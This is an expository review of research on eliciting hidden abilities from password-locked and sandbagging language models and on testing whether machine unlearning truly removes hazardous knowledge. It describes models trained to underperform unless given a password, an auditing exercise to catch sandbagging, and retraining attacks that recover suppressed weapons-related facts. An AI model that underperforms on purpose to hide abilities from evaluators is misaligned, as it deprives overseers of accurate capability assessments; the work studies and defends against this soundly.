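Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several methods, including expert iteration. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems once each, and the trainer kept the best 64 answers and trained the model on them. The model did this for 50 rounds, generating a total of 32,000 answers.

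Like GRPO, expert iteration needs a model that sometimes succeeds by luck. At a 10% success rate, a round of 640 answers yields about 64 correct ones, enough to fill the training set. At 0.1%, about half of all rounds (0.999⁶⁴⁰) contain no correct answers, and in those rounds the trainer picks 64 wrong ones at random.

The results fit this account. Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors when the weak answers used in the lock were good enough. They did worse on maths, where Pythia-1B rarely gets anything right. In an extreme test, the team locked models to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution, and RL could not find good answers to reinforce. SFT still unlocked these models with only slightly more demonstrations than usual.

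RL's failure there therefore did not show that the ability was missing. A short round of SFT on a few mediocre answers also made RL much more effective, as the warm-up did for the hint-following models. The choice of algorithm mattered too, as the team had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used RL method, to work at all.

### When only the message format changes

The layout of the prompt can limit what fine-tuning achieves, even with plenty of good examples. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tested this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. The model had to choose the next move in a chess game. In one format, a single message contained the whole game so far. In the other, each move was a separate message, with the user playing one side and the model the other.

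Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% with the best prompts to slightly more than 25% with the worst. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences among five differently worded single-message prompts, and the resulting models usually chose the same moves. Models tuned on separate messages still made more illegal moves, and they agreed with the tuned single-message models less often than untuned single-message models did.

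A related OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting made illegal moves only about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. No fine-tuned version of the chat model matched these rates. This hints that the chat model has an ability that fine-tuning didn't bring out, but the two models were trained differently, so the chat model may have lost some of that ability.

The post originally drew a broader conclusion. Fabien Roger, who helped create the password-locked models, thought the original title oversold the results and proposed the present one in a comment. He asked how many examples and runs the study had used, whether it had tuned the learning rate, and whether the gap would remain if the models were trained on expert moves. In his own experiments, fine-tuning was "severely underpowered" with too few passes or the wrong learning rate. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning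 service used a very small adapter. The chess result may therefore be due as much to weak fine-tuning as to format.

Both explanations are reasons not to treat a fine-tuned score as an upper bound. The score shows that the model can do at least that well, but another format or a better-tuned run might do better. This matters most when many people can fine-tune the model after its release. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of finding a much better format, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will find it. *The Elicitation Game*, a later test of elicitation methods on models with password-protected abilities, notes that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

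### The password makes the ability easier to restore

The researchers who studied the 15 backdoors also tested whether the password itself affects how easily training restores normal behaviour. They trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad maths problems unless the prompt contained a password, and varied the share of training examples that included it. They then trained these models without the password, on answers from the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. As with the backdoors, password locking made it easier to restore normal behaviour (here, nearly full performance), and reducing the share of password examples made it harder.

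The researchers suspect that training examples with the password keep the normal behaviour salient, so later training can easily bring it back. Without these examples, it is hard to show that the ability is still there, but including them makes the ability easier to recover and so biases any measurement of how powerful elicitation is. Using fewer of them reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

There are other signs that password locks are weak. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved its performance on two of the four tasks, although these answers were no better than those the locked model was already giving. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that supplying the opening words of a locked model's response partly restores the hidden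 ability without any training.

Locks added at the end of training may be especially shallow, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models that were locked from the start. These models applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers, and their weak answers treated half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. They needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, but still few. If the same ratio applied to the larger models, one that needed a single demonstration would need at most four. That is a large assumption, because the small models had only 18 million weights, and even they were trained directly on correct answers in the examples with the password.

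Naturally hidden abilities may lack this advantage. A model might have the knowledge for a task without ever having seen a good answer to it, so the right behaviour would be less salient and need more examples. In a summary of the password-locked experiments, Roger and Greenblatt say that natural cases could also be easier, because nobody has trained an ordinary model to perform badly, and because good demonstrations in a few domains may generalise very widely, as general training for helpfulness does. The experiments therefore support the claim that a few good demonstrations and many training passes will usually bring out one kind of hidden ability, where the model has practised good answers and still produces them under some prompt.

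### What a team of evaluators could do in 80 hours

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The exercise had deadlines like those of real evaluations. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. In the phase that allowed fine-tuning, the second team had 80 person-hours and up to 16 example solutions from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. The limit on examples represented the small number that people could write by hand for a real test.

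The team used one example per test, trained on it for many passes and kept the version that scored best. This always raised the first underperforming model, Cedar, above its password score. It would also have worked on the second, Oak, but Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges that required software tools. The team ran out of time to set up training for tool use and missed Oak's underperformance. Training on one example takes little compute, so the limit was staff time. A report that gave only the number of training steps would not have shown this.

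Later analysis showed that training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. Some models with nothing hidden also improved, including two that gained 10 points on one test each. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that the original model was hiding that much ability. The training may have taught the model some new ability, or the password may not bring out everything it can do.

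An evaluator should choose between the scores based on what access users will have to the model. If users can only send prompts, the password score is closer to what they could get from it. If they can download and retrain the model, the fine-tuned score is more relevant, whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on examples of the actual test task for now, but they warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons.

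Their method also relied on a stronger model to write the solution. Someone evaluating the most capable model available has no stronger model to use and may have to rely on human demonstrations. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating people. Greenblatt and colleagues raise a similar concern about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company elicited weapons-related and hacking abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was much worse at these tasks, more of its demonstrations might not have helped, just as more examples from Llama-7B did not bring the locked models up to their password scores.

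## Unlearned facts that return after retraining on other facts

When developers try to delete knowledge from a model, such as facts about a dangerous virus, they have no password they can enter to check whether the knowledge is still there, as they would with a password-locked model.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget something without training a new one from scratch. It began as a response to privacy law, because people can ask a company to delete their data after a model has been trained on it. Researchers later extended it to copyrighted books, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). The trainer usually needs a forget set, which contains text examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what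 it should keep.

### Two ways to make a model forget

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set. It minimises

loss = −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

where α sets how strongly training protects the retained knowledge. With α = 0, this is pure gradient ascent. The danger is visible in the formula. The error is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it has no upper limit, and training can keep lowering the loss by making the forgotten text even less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it. A method of this kind left one of the hint-following models incoherent.

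RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. If h(t) is the activity at token t and h₀(t) is the original model's activity there, RMU minimises

loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on the retain set

Here u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. The first term pushes the activity towards meaningless noise when the text concerns the forbidden subject, and the second keeps it unchanged otherwise. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as very sensitive to keywords, distorting the activity for the rest of the prompt once a hazardous concept appears. RMU therefore seems to block the knowledge rather than delete it.

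### Retraining without giving away the answers

Any model would eventually learn the forgotten facts if it were retrained on them directly, so that kind of retraining can't by itself show that the unlearned model still had them.

Retraining on different facts can also reveal answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark about 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the facts they tested. The questions evidently contained patterns that made the right options easier to guess.

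Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this problem. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

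where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the correct answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can rerun history to measure this directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another.
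2. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. They apply the unlearning method to both sets.
4. They train the unlearned model on T.
5. They test it on V.

Two of the facts are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose the Pac-Man fact is in T and the Juan Carlos fact is in V. After unlearning, the model can't reliably pick 1975 from the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The tester then trains it on Pac-Man and the other events in T. Those dates don't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king. So if the model now chooses 1975, and does equally well on the rest of V, the dates in V must still have been in its weights.

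The score is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same training, so both models benefit equally from practice with the question format. Each experiment used 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Suppose that, after training on T, the original model answers correctly on 126 of the 157 facts in V, while the unlearned model goes from 47 before the training to 113 after it. The unlearned model's recovery rate is then 113 / 126, or 90%.

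This formula counts correct guesses as recovery. With four options, a model that knows nothing would get about 39 of the 157 right, for a recovery rate of 31%. Subtracting 39 from both numbers in the example lowers the recovery rate from 90% to 85%. The correction changes high rates only slightly, but an uncorrected rate of around 30% can mean that the model recovered none of the unlearned facts.

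### At least 88% of the accuracy returned

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from pretraining. One contained dates of twentieth-century events, another came from the MMLU exam, and the third came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Many WMDP questions overlapped. Two, for example, were about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Strict filtering cut the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785.

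They tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. For the main comparison, they chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions for retraining and the final test. They retrained at six learning rates and kept the best result, so that one unsuitable rate could not make the facts look deleted.

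The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts. The sampling error in each accuracy was at most about 5.5 percentage points, far too small to explain this recovery. The methods had mostly suppressed the facts, so a tester who looked only at the scores before retraining would have wrongly concluded that the model had been repaired.

When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the historical dates still came back after retraining. RMU's failure to remove them was therefore not caused by the need to protect other knowledge.

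### Facts planted for the experiment

The results differed for the fourth set of facts, which paired random names with random years of birth, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965". Llama could not have known these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A Llama model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T. So if the original model scored close to 100% before unlearning, the models unlearned with those two methods did little better after retraining than one that had never learned the birthdays.

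In an early version of the paper, retraining did recover the birthdays, largely because the dataset accidentally listed a few names more than once, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after these two methods disappeared.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. The distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw suggests another possible reason. They call it untraining when the goal is to cancel the effect of particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about a subject. If D is all the training data, S the forget set and S_full every training example of the subject, the two goals are

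untraining: a model like one trained on D without S

unlearning: a model like one trained on D without S_full

The forget set for the planted birthdays covers everything the model ever read about them, so the goals coincide. The forget set for Juan Carlos holds a few sentences, while the pretraining data probably mentioned his accession in many documents that the trainer can't list. His accession date is then harder to remove, even though the test question looks the same.

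This is a problem for unlearning benchmarks. The widely used TOFU and MUSE both start by fine-tuning new knowledge into the model. *SoK* (2025) notes that this knowledge is separate from pretrained knowledge and easier to control. A method could do well on these benchmarks and still fail on what a model learned from the web. This is another reason to doubt that a fix tested on model organisms will work on failures that came from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger used only one planted dataset, and some planted behaviours are hard to remove, as the full-weight backdoors showed.

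### Benign data and the wording of the questions

Forgotten material can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In benign relearning, a developer trains an unlearned model on harmless data that contains none of the forgotten answers, and the model starts giving those answers again. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded that this happens mainly when the new data is about a related topic.

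*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that BLUR's comparison was unequal because it trained for one pass through each dataset, so models trained on larger datasets received more steps. When the models received equal steps and each model's best score at any step was counted, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored unlearned Harry Potter material about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

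Sentence structure mattered more than topic in whether retraining restored forgotten facts. In TOFU, the model had to forget the full names of certain authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One set of retraining data asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for different authors' full names, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of them, while the second restored them within a few updates. The guessing problem that Feng and colleagues found is unlikely to explain this, because the model had to write the full names exactly.

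Most of a typical answer is a template, "The full name of the fictitious author born in … is", and only the last few words are the name the model was meant to forget. Unlearning raised the error much more on the template than on the name, so when training on other authors' names repaired the template, the forgotten names reappeared.

The mitigation had been weak partly because its data were too uniform. When the researchers had GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many different ways, unlearning suppressed names and templates about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions.

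The format of the retraining data affects how well a recovery test can detect suppressed facts. Deeb and Roger used the same question format for T and V, which gave suppressed facts a good chance of returning. Feng and colleagues found that recovery usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data.

The subject matter of the retraining can also change how methods rank. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared RMU with NPO, a method that treats the forgotten text as answers to avoid. After training on unrelated tasks, recovery scores were 0.32 to 0.36 for RMU and 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO. After training on material related to the forgotten subject, RMU's recovery score was slightly higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.69 for NPO. Testing only one kind of retraining would not show which method was more durable.

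### Newer methods, compared after equal forgetting

The 88% figure could be misread as evidence that pretrained facts are impossible to remove. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with older and newer methods. These are their results for the historical dates, in per cent, with MMLU as the measure of general knowledge:

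| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After training on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | not tested | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 | 64.0 | 63.9 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

MLP Breaking trains parts of the network to produce outputs unlike their original ones. CIR filters out the components of each weight update that affect many kinds of text. MCU, the new method, excludes from the unlearning loss the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most.

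Xiao and colleagues found that older methods mainly change those high-variance directions, which retraining quickly restores. In their simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−k × variance × number of training steps)

where k is a constant. Suppose that retraining reverses 95% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps would reverse only about 3%. MCU therefore tries to put the forgetting into low-variance directions.

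The methods are hard to compare directly because the models do not all have the same accuracy before retraining. On the cybersecurity questions, retraining raised accuracy by 5.7 points with MCU and by 17.0 without it. But the MCU model had forgotten less, scoring 25.9% before retraining compared with 20.2% for the model without MCU. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared versions with almost equal accuracy after unlearning. Accuracy then rose by 8.7 points with MCU and 15.3 without it, so MCU's advantage shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6. On the biology questions, the advantage stayed at 4.0 points.

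The tests use only about 41 cybersecurity questions (a fifth of 203) and 29 biology questions (a fifth of 144), so the biology difference amounts to roughly one question. Xiao and colleagues score the probability of the right option, which is less noisy than counting right answers, but a repeat on more questions would be useful. The much larger gap between RMU and the newer combinations is harder to attribute to chance.

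Two unlearning methods can cause similar forgetting at first but differ in how much knowledge returns after retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared RMU with FRP, a method that deletes selected weights. RMU caused slightly more forgetting before retraining (a score of 0.056, compared with 0.062 for FRP), but about ten times as much knowledge returned afterwards.

### When retraining recovers nothing

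A model may fail to recover its forgotten facts because it can no longer do much at all. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined this with a measure of how an unlearning method changes a model internally. For each weight, they calculate how strongly the model's error on a collection of text responds to that weight:

F = average of (gradient of the error with respect to the weight)²

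They then compare the full list of these values before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖

TRIAGE calculates the shift separately for the forgotten material, related material that the model should keep, and ordinary Wikipedia text. A large shift on ordinary text suggests that the damage has spread. Ataee and Triantafillou applied TRIAGE to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone various methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge, then retrained each version on 50 documents from the forget set.

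| Methods | Shift on ordinary text | Accuracy regained on the forgotten subject |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The first group had hardly forgotten anything, so it had nothing to regain, and the third had collapsed. This is why these two groups look the most robust when judged only by the last column. Gradient difference had cut accuracy on related questions by 59%, close to the level of guessing. The model's typical probability for each token of the forgotten text had fallen by a factor of about 10⁷², an extreme case of the runaway loss described earlier.

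The retraining was also light, at roughly 60 steps with a single learning rate. Deeb and Roger had recovered at least 88% of the accuracy after gradient difference, but their unlearned models had kept nearly all their other knowledge, and they retrained on 628 facts with several learning rates. The two results for gradient difference are compatible because Deeb and Roger applied the method carefully, while the other application damaged the model's remaining knowledge.

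Milder damage can mislead in the same way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tested whether earlier turns in a conversation could bring forgotten knowledge back. This happened less often when unlearning used a higher learning rate, but the study attributes the improvement mainly to the model becoming less responsive to the conversation in general. One way to check for general damage, shown in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is to compare the unlearned model with an undertrained model that has equally poor general performance.

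The recovery attempt may be too weak even when the model is undamaged. Deeb and Roger ran their test on a model protected by RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful retraining difficult. After searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who stopped early might have concluded that RepNoise had removed the information.

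One way to estimate the power of a recovery test is to try it on facts known to remain in the model. Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. The birthdays therefore remained stored in the first half. Unlearning cut accuracy on them to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%. This shows that the test can recover planted facts that are only hidden, so its failure on the ordinary birthday models is better evidence that little was left.

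But the test depends on T and V being hidden in a similar way, so that undoing one undoes the other. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not reveal V. This warning is relevant to MCU because Xiao and colleagues argue that low-variance directions hold details specific to individual examples, and that retraining on related examples can't reconstruct them. If so, training on T could fail to recover V either because MCU removed the facts or because it hid each one separately.

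A second, stronger attack trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on T. The MCU model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in V rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%, while the same attack raised a gradient-ascent model's accuracy from 25.2% to 58.6%. The MCU model's general knowledge was almost intact, so collapse is unlikely to explain the small gain. This is good evidence that MCU makes the facts harder to recover, but the second attack also relied on training on T to recover V, so it would miss facts hidden one by one.

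## Relearning compared with models that never learned the material

Training a model on some forgotten facts to recover others works only if the unlearning method hid them all in a similar way. A tester can avoid that assumption by retraining the model on all the forgotten material and measuring how quickly it learns. But the tester can't tell whether relearning in 100 steps, for example, is fast without knowing how long a model that never learned the material would take.

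Savings are the unlearned model's advantage over that control:

savings = 1 − (relearning cost for the unlearned model ÷ learning cost for the never-learned control)

The training needed to relearn material can be measured in steps, examples or tokens. Suppose an unlearned model needs 100 steps to regain a deleted subject. If a control that never learned the subject needs 1,000 steps, the savings are 90%, a strong sign of suppression. If the control needs 110 steps, the savings are only 9%. If it needs 80, they are −25%, meaning the unlearned model learns the subject more slowly than the control.

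The idea goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. He could measure these savings by comparing relearning with the original learning. A language model learns a subject gradually, mixed with everything else in its pretraining data, so researchers usually can't tell how much training the original learning took and need a separate control. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier measure called the Anamnesis Index, which is close to 1 when unlearning has worked and savings are near zero, and much lower when information remains.

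A tester can train each model for a fixed number of steps and compare how much returns, instead of training until each model reaches a target. *UNO* (2025) did this with image generators that had unlearned one class of picture, giving each 50 steps of training on 20 examples. The control was a model retrained without that class. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less than the control learned, but on celebrity faces, every one regained more. Each figure comes from a single run, but a tester who had used only the digits would have missed the opposite result on faces.

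### Matching the outputs of a model that never learned

The ideal result of unlearning, judged by behaviour, is a model whose answers are indistinguishable from those of a never-learned control. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that reaches this ideal has really lost the material. They trained small models from scratch, so they could build the control exactly, in two settings:

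| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Material to keep | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Material to forget | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of each language | All four operations, mixed with English text |
| Control's training | The English half only | The same number of steps, with extra English in place of the forgotten operations |

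The arithmetic problems used whole numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. Some were equations and others were short word problems.

Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to copy the control's outputs on both kinds of material. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position in the text, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

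sum over all tokens of p_teacher × log(p_teacher ÷ p_student)

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.15. For comparison, Lee and colleagues distilled the same teacher into a second student that started from random weights and had never learned anything.

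The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, so both behaved almost exactly like a model that had never been trained on Korean or on multiplication. The researchers then trained the two students and the teacher on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and compared the best result each model reached after a given number of steps.

The student that started as the original model relearned Korean much faster than the other two models at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the teacher. The two students' answers were indistinguishable on the texts used for matching, so testing those answers could not have revealed this difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that training a model's outputs is probably not enough to remove an ability, even when the developer has a perfect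 example to copy.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Developers don't normally have a model that never learned the material they want to remove. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the perfect teacher with models that had been unlearned by ordinary methods, namely gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its guesses evenly over all tokens when it reads the material to be forgotten. They distilled each of these models into a student with random weights. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer showed the ability, so it had little chance to pick up what remained in the teacher's weights.

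These students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the never-learned control. RMU had the weakest result, in arithmetic. The RMU teacher got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, down from 87.5%, and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved about 80% of the former and 1.3% of the latter. A student trained on a poor teacher's outputs inherits its faults, including any of the forgotten ability that still shows in those outputs.

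Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repairs the damage by distillation. Every weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how far the weights move towards it. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. At these settings the damage comes mostly from shrinking the weights, and the researchers found that α mattered much more than β. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher until the student regains 95% of its performance on the material to keep.

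Greater damage slowed relearning, but repair then took more compute. In the language setting, α = 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the relearning speed of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining needed. This is in addition to the compute used to train the original model. UNDO's main practical advantage is that only 0.01% of the pretraining data has to be labelled as material to forget, whereas perfect filtering requires someone to check all of it.

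UNDO did less well on a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It slowed relearning, but it cut the MMLU score by 4.88%, and its overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods. This is weak evidence against UNDO, because the attempt was small. With α = 0.6, the earlier models needed distillation on 20–35% of their pretraining data to recover. Lee and colleagues could distill on only 0.015% of Gemma's, so they had to use a milder α of 0.25. When they tried 0.6 on Gemma, MMLU accuracy stayed at 25%, the level of random guessing.

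The Gemma tests also showed that measured savings can depend on the retraining method. Models protected by RepNoise, the defence against harmful retraining, resisted some kinds of retraining well but relearned much more easily if the tester first shrank and perturbed the weights slightly. The tester should therefore compare the smallest amount of retraining they can find that lets each model, including the control, learn the material.

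### Controls with the same experience

The fast-learning student in the oracle experiment knew some Korean, but it had also received more training in total than either the teacher or the other student, because it had gone through pretraining and then distillation. A network trained for longer might learn any new language faster. Two experiments from 2026 address this kind of objection by giving the control as much related experience as possible without training it on the material itself.

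Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for single facts. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and 576 invented facts, such as that the element of someone called Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact had three possible histories:

- In the learned history, the model reads that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- In the control history, it reads about Myrorak's registry code and reads that zoridium is the element of someone else, so it meets both names but never the connection.
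- In the wrong-answer history, it reads that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou taught each model the correct fact and tracked the log-odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability among eight candidates. Averaged over five points in the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose by 0.177 more in the learned history than in the control history. The difference is small, equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to about 54%, but it appeared in all three runs.

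Prior learning reduced the training needed by about 0.69 updates. A model needed just under four updates to learn a completely new fact to a probability of 90%, so Zhou puts the reduction at about 18%. The wrong-answer history gave no advantage over the control (the estimate was −5%), so practice with the question alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The 18% is less secure than the difference in log-odds because the count of updates includes a head start. The models in the learned history had not completely forgotten the facts, so they began retraining with log-odds about 0.4 higher than the controls. A model that starts closer to the target will normally reach it sooner, even if it learns no faster. Zhou's main measure subtracts each model's starting level, and the advantage remained after further adjustment for that level.

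Zhou originally planned to wait until models with the two histories gave equivalent answers. The only recipe that came close ruined the model, leaving models with either history at chance. The planned limit for equivalence, a distance of 0.03 between the models' answers, was also too strict, because models with the same history but different random training seeds differed by 0.040. Showing that an unlearned model matches a never-learned control requires first knowing how much two such controls differ from each other.

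*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports more complete forgetting in speech-recognition models. The researchers were interested in people adopted from abroad as children, who lose their first language but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. They trained models on one language for up to 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% scored when scrambled input replaced the speech and the model had to guess from the preceding text.

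When these models trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only ever learned French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a better-matched control, models that had learned English first and then French. If the French-only model takes 1,000 steps, the German-first model takes 857 and the English-first model about 983. Having learned some other language first therefore accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

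Plantinga and colleagues also located the traces by exchanging groups of layers between German-first and French-only models. The difference in learning speed shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers, which process sounds before the network identifies them as speech sounds. Savings of 14% mean that the model still needed 86% as much training as it would to learn German for the first time. This result is much closer to removal than to suppression, although a test of German accuracy before retraining would have suggested that nothing was left.

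### Filtered models as the reference for real absence

For larger models, the closest thing to a control that never learned the material is a model whose developers filtered that material out of its pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text with the medical content filtered out, and compared them with a model that had undergone RMU after pretraining. They then fine-tuned all the models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each model predicted medical text as well as an ordinary unfiltered model.

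They tried three kinds of filtering, which give three different savings for the same unlearned model at the largest size:

| Control | Tokens needed, compared with the RMU model | Savings of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Drops whole medical documents | 1.5 times as many | 33% |
| Keeps medical words but doesn't train the model to predict them | 3 times as many | 67% |
| Replaces medical words with a placeholder | 13 times as many | 92% |

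The RMU model relearned fastest even though it started much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Its error dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' error fell gradually.

The savings vary so much because some controls learned more medicine than others. Dropping medical documents leaves medical passages in texts about other subjects, and models can learn from those passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. The model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. A control that has learned a little of the subject makes the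 savings look too small, so 33% is probably an underestimate.

Labelling errors in the data can also make a filtered control less reliable. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests a pretraining method meant to tolerate such errors by confining the target knowledge to designated weights. In its small bilingual experiment, very little information from unlabelled examples leaked into the rest of the network.

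In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered at a larger scale. They removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards had withstood.

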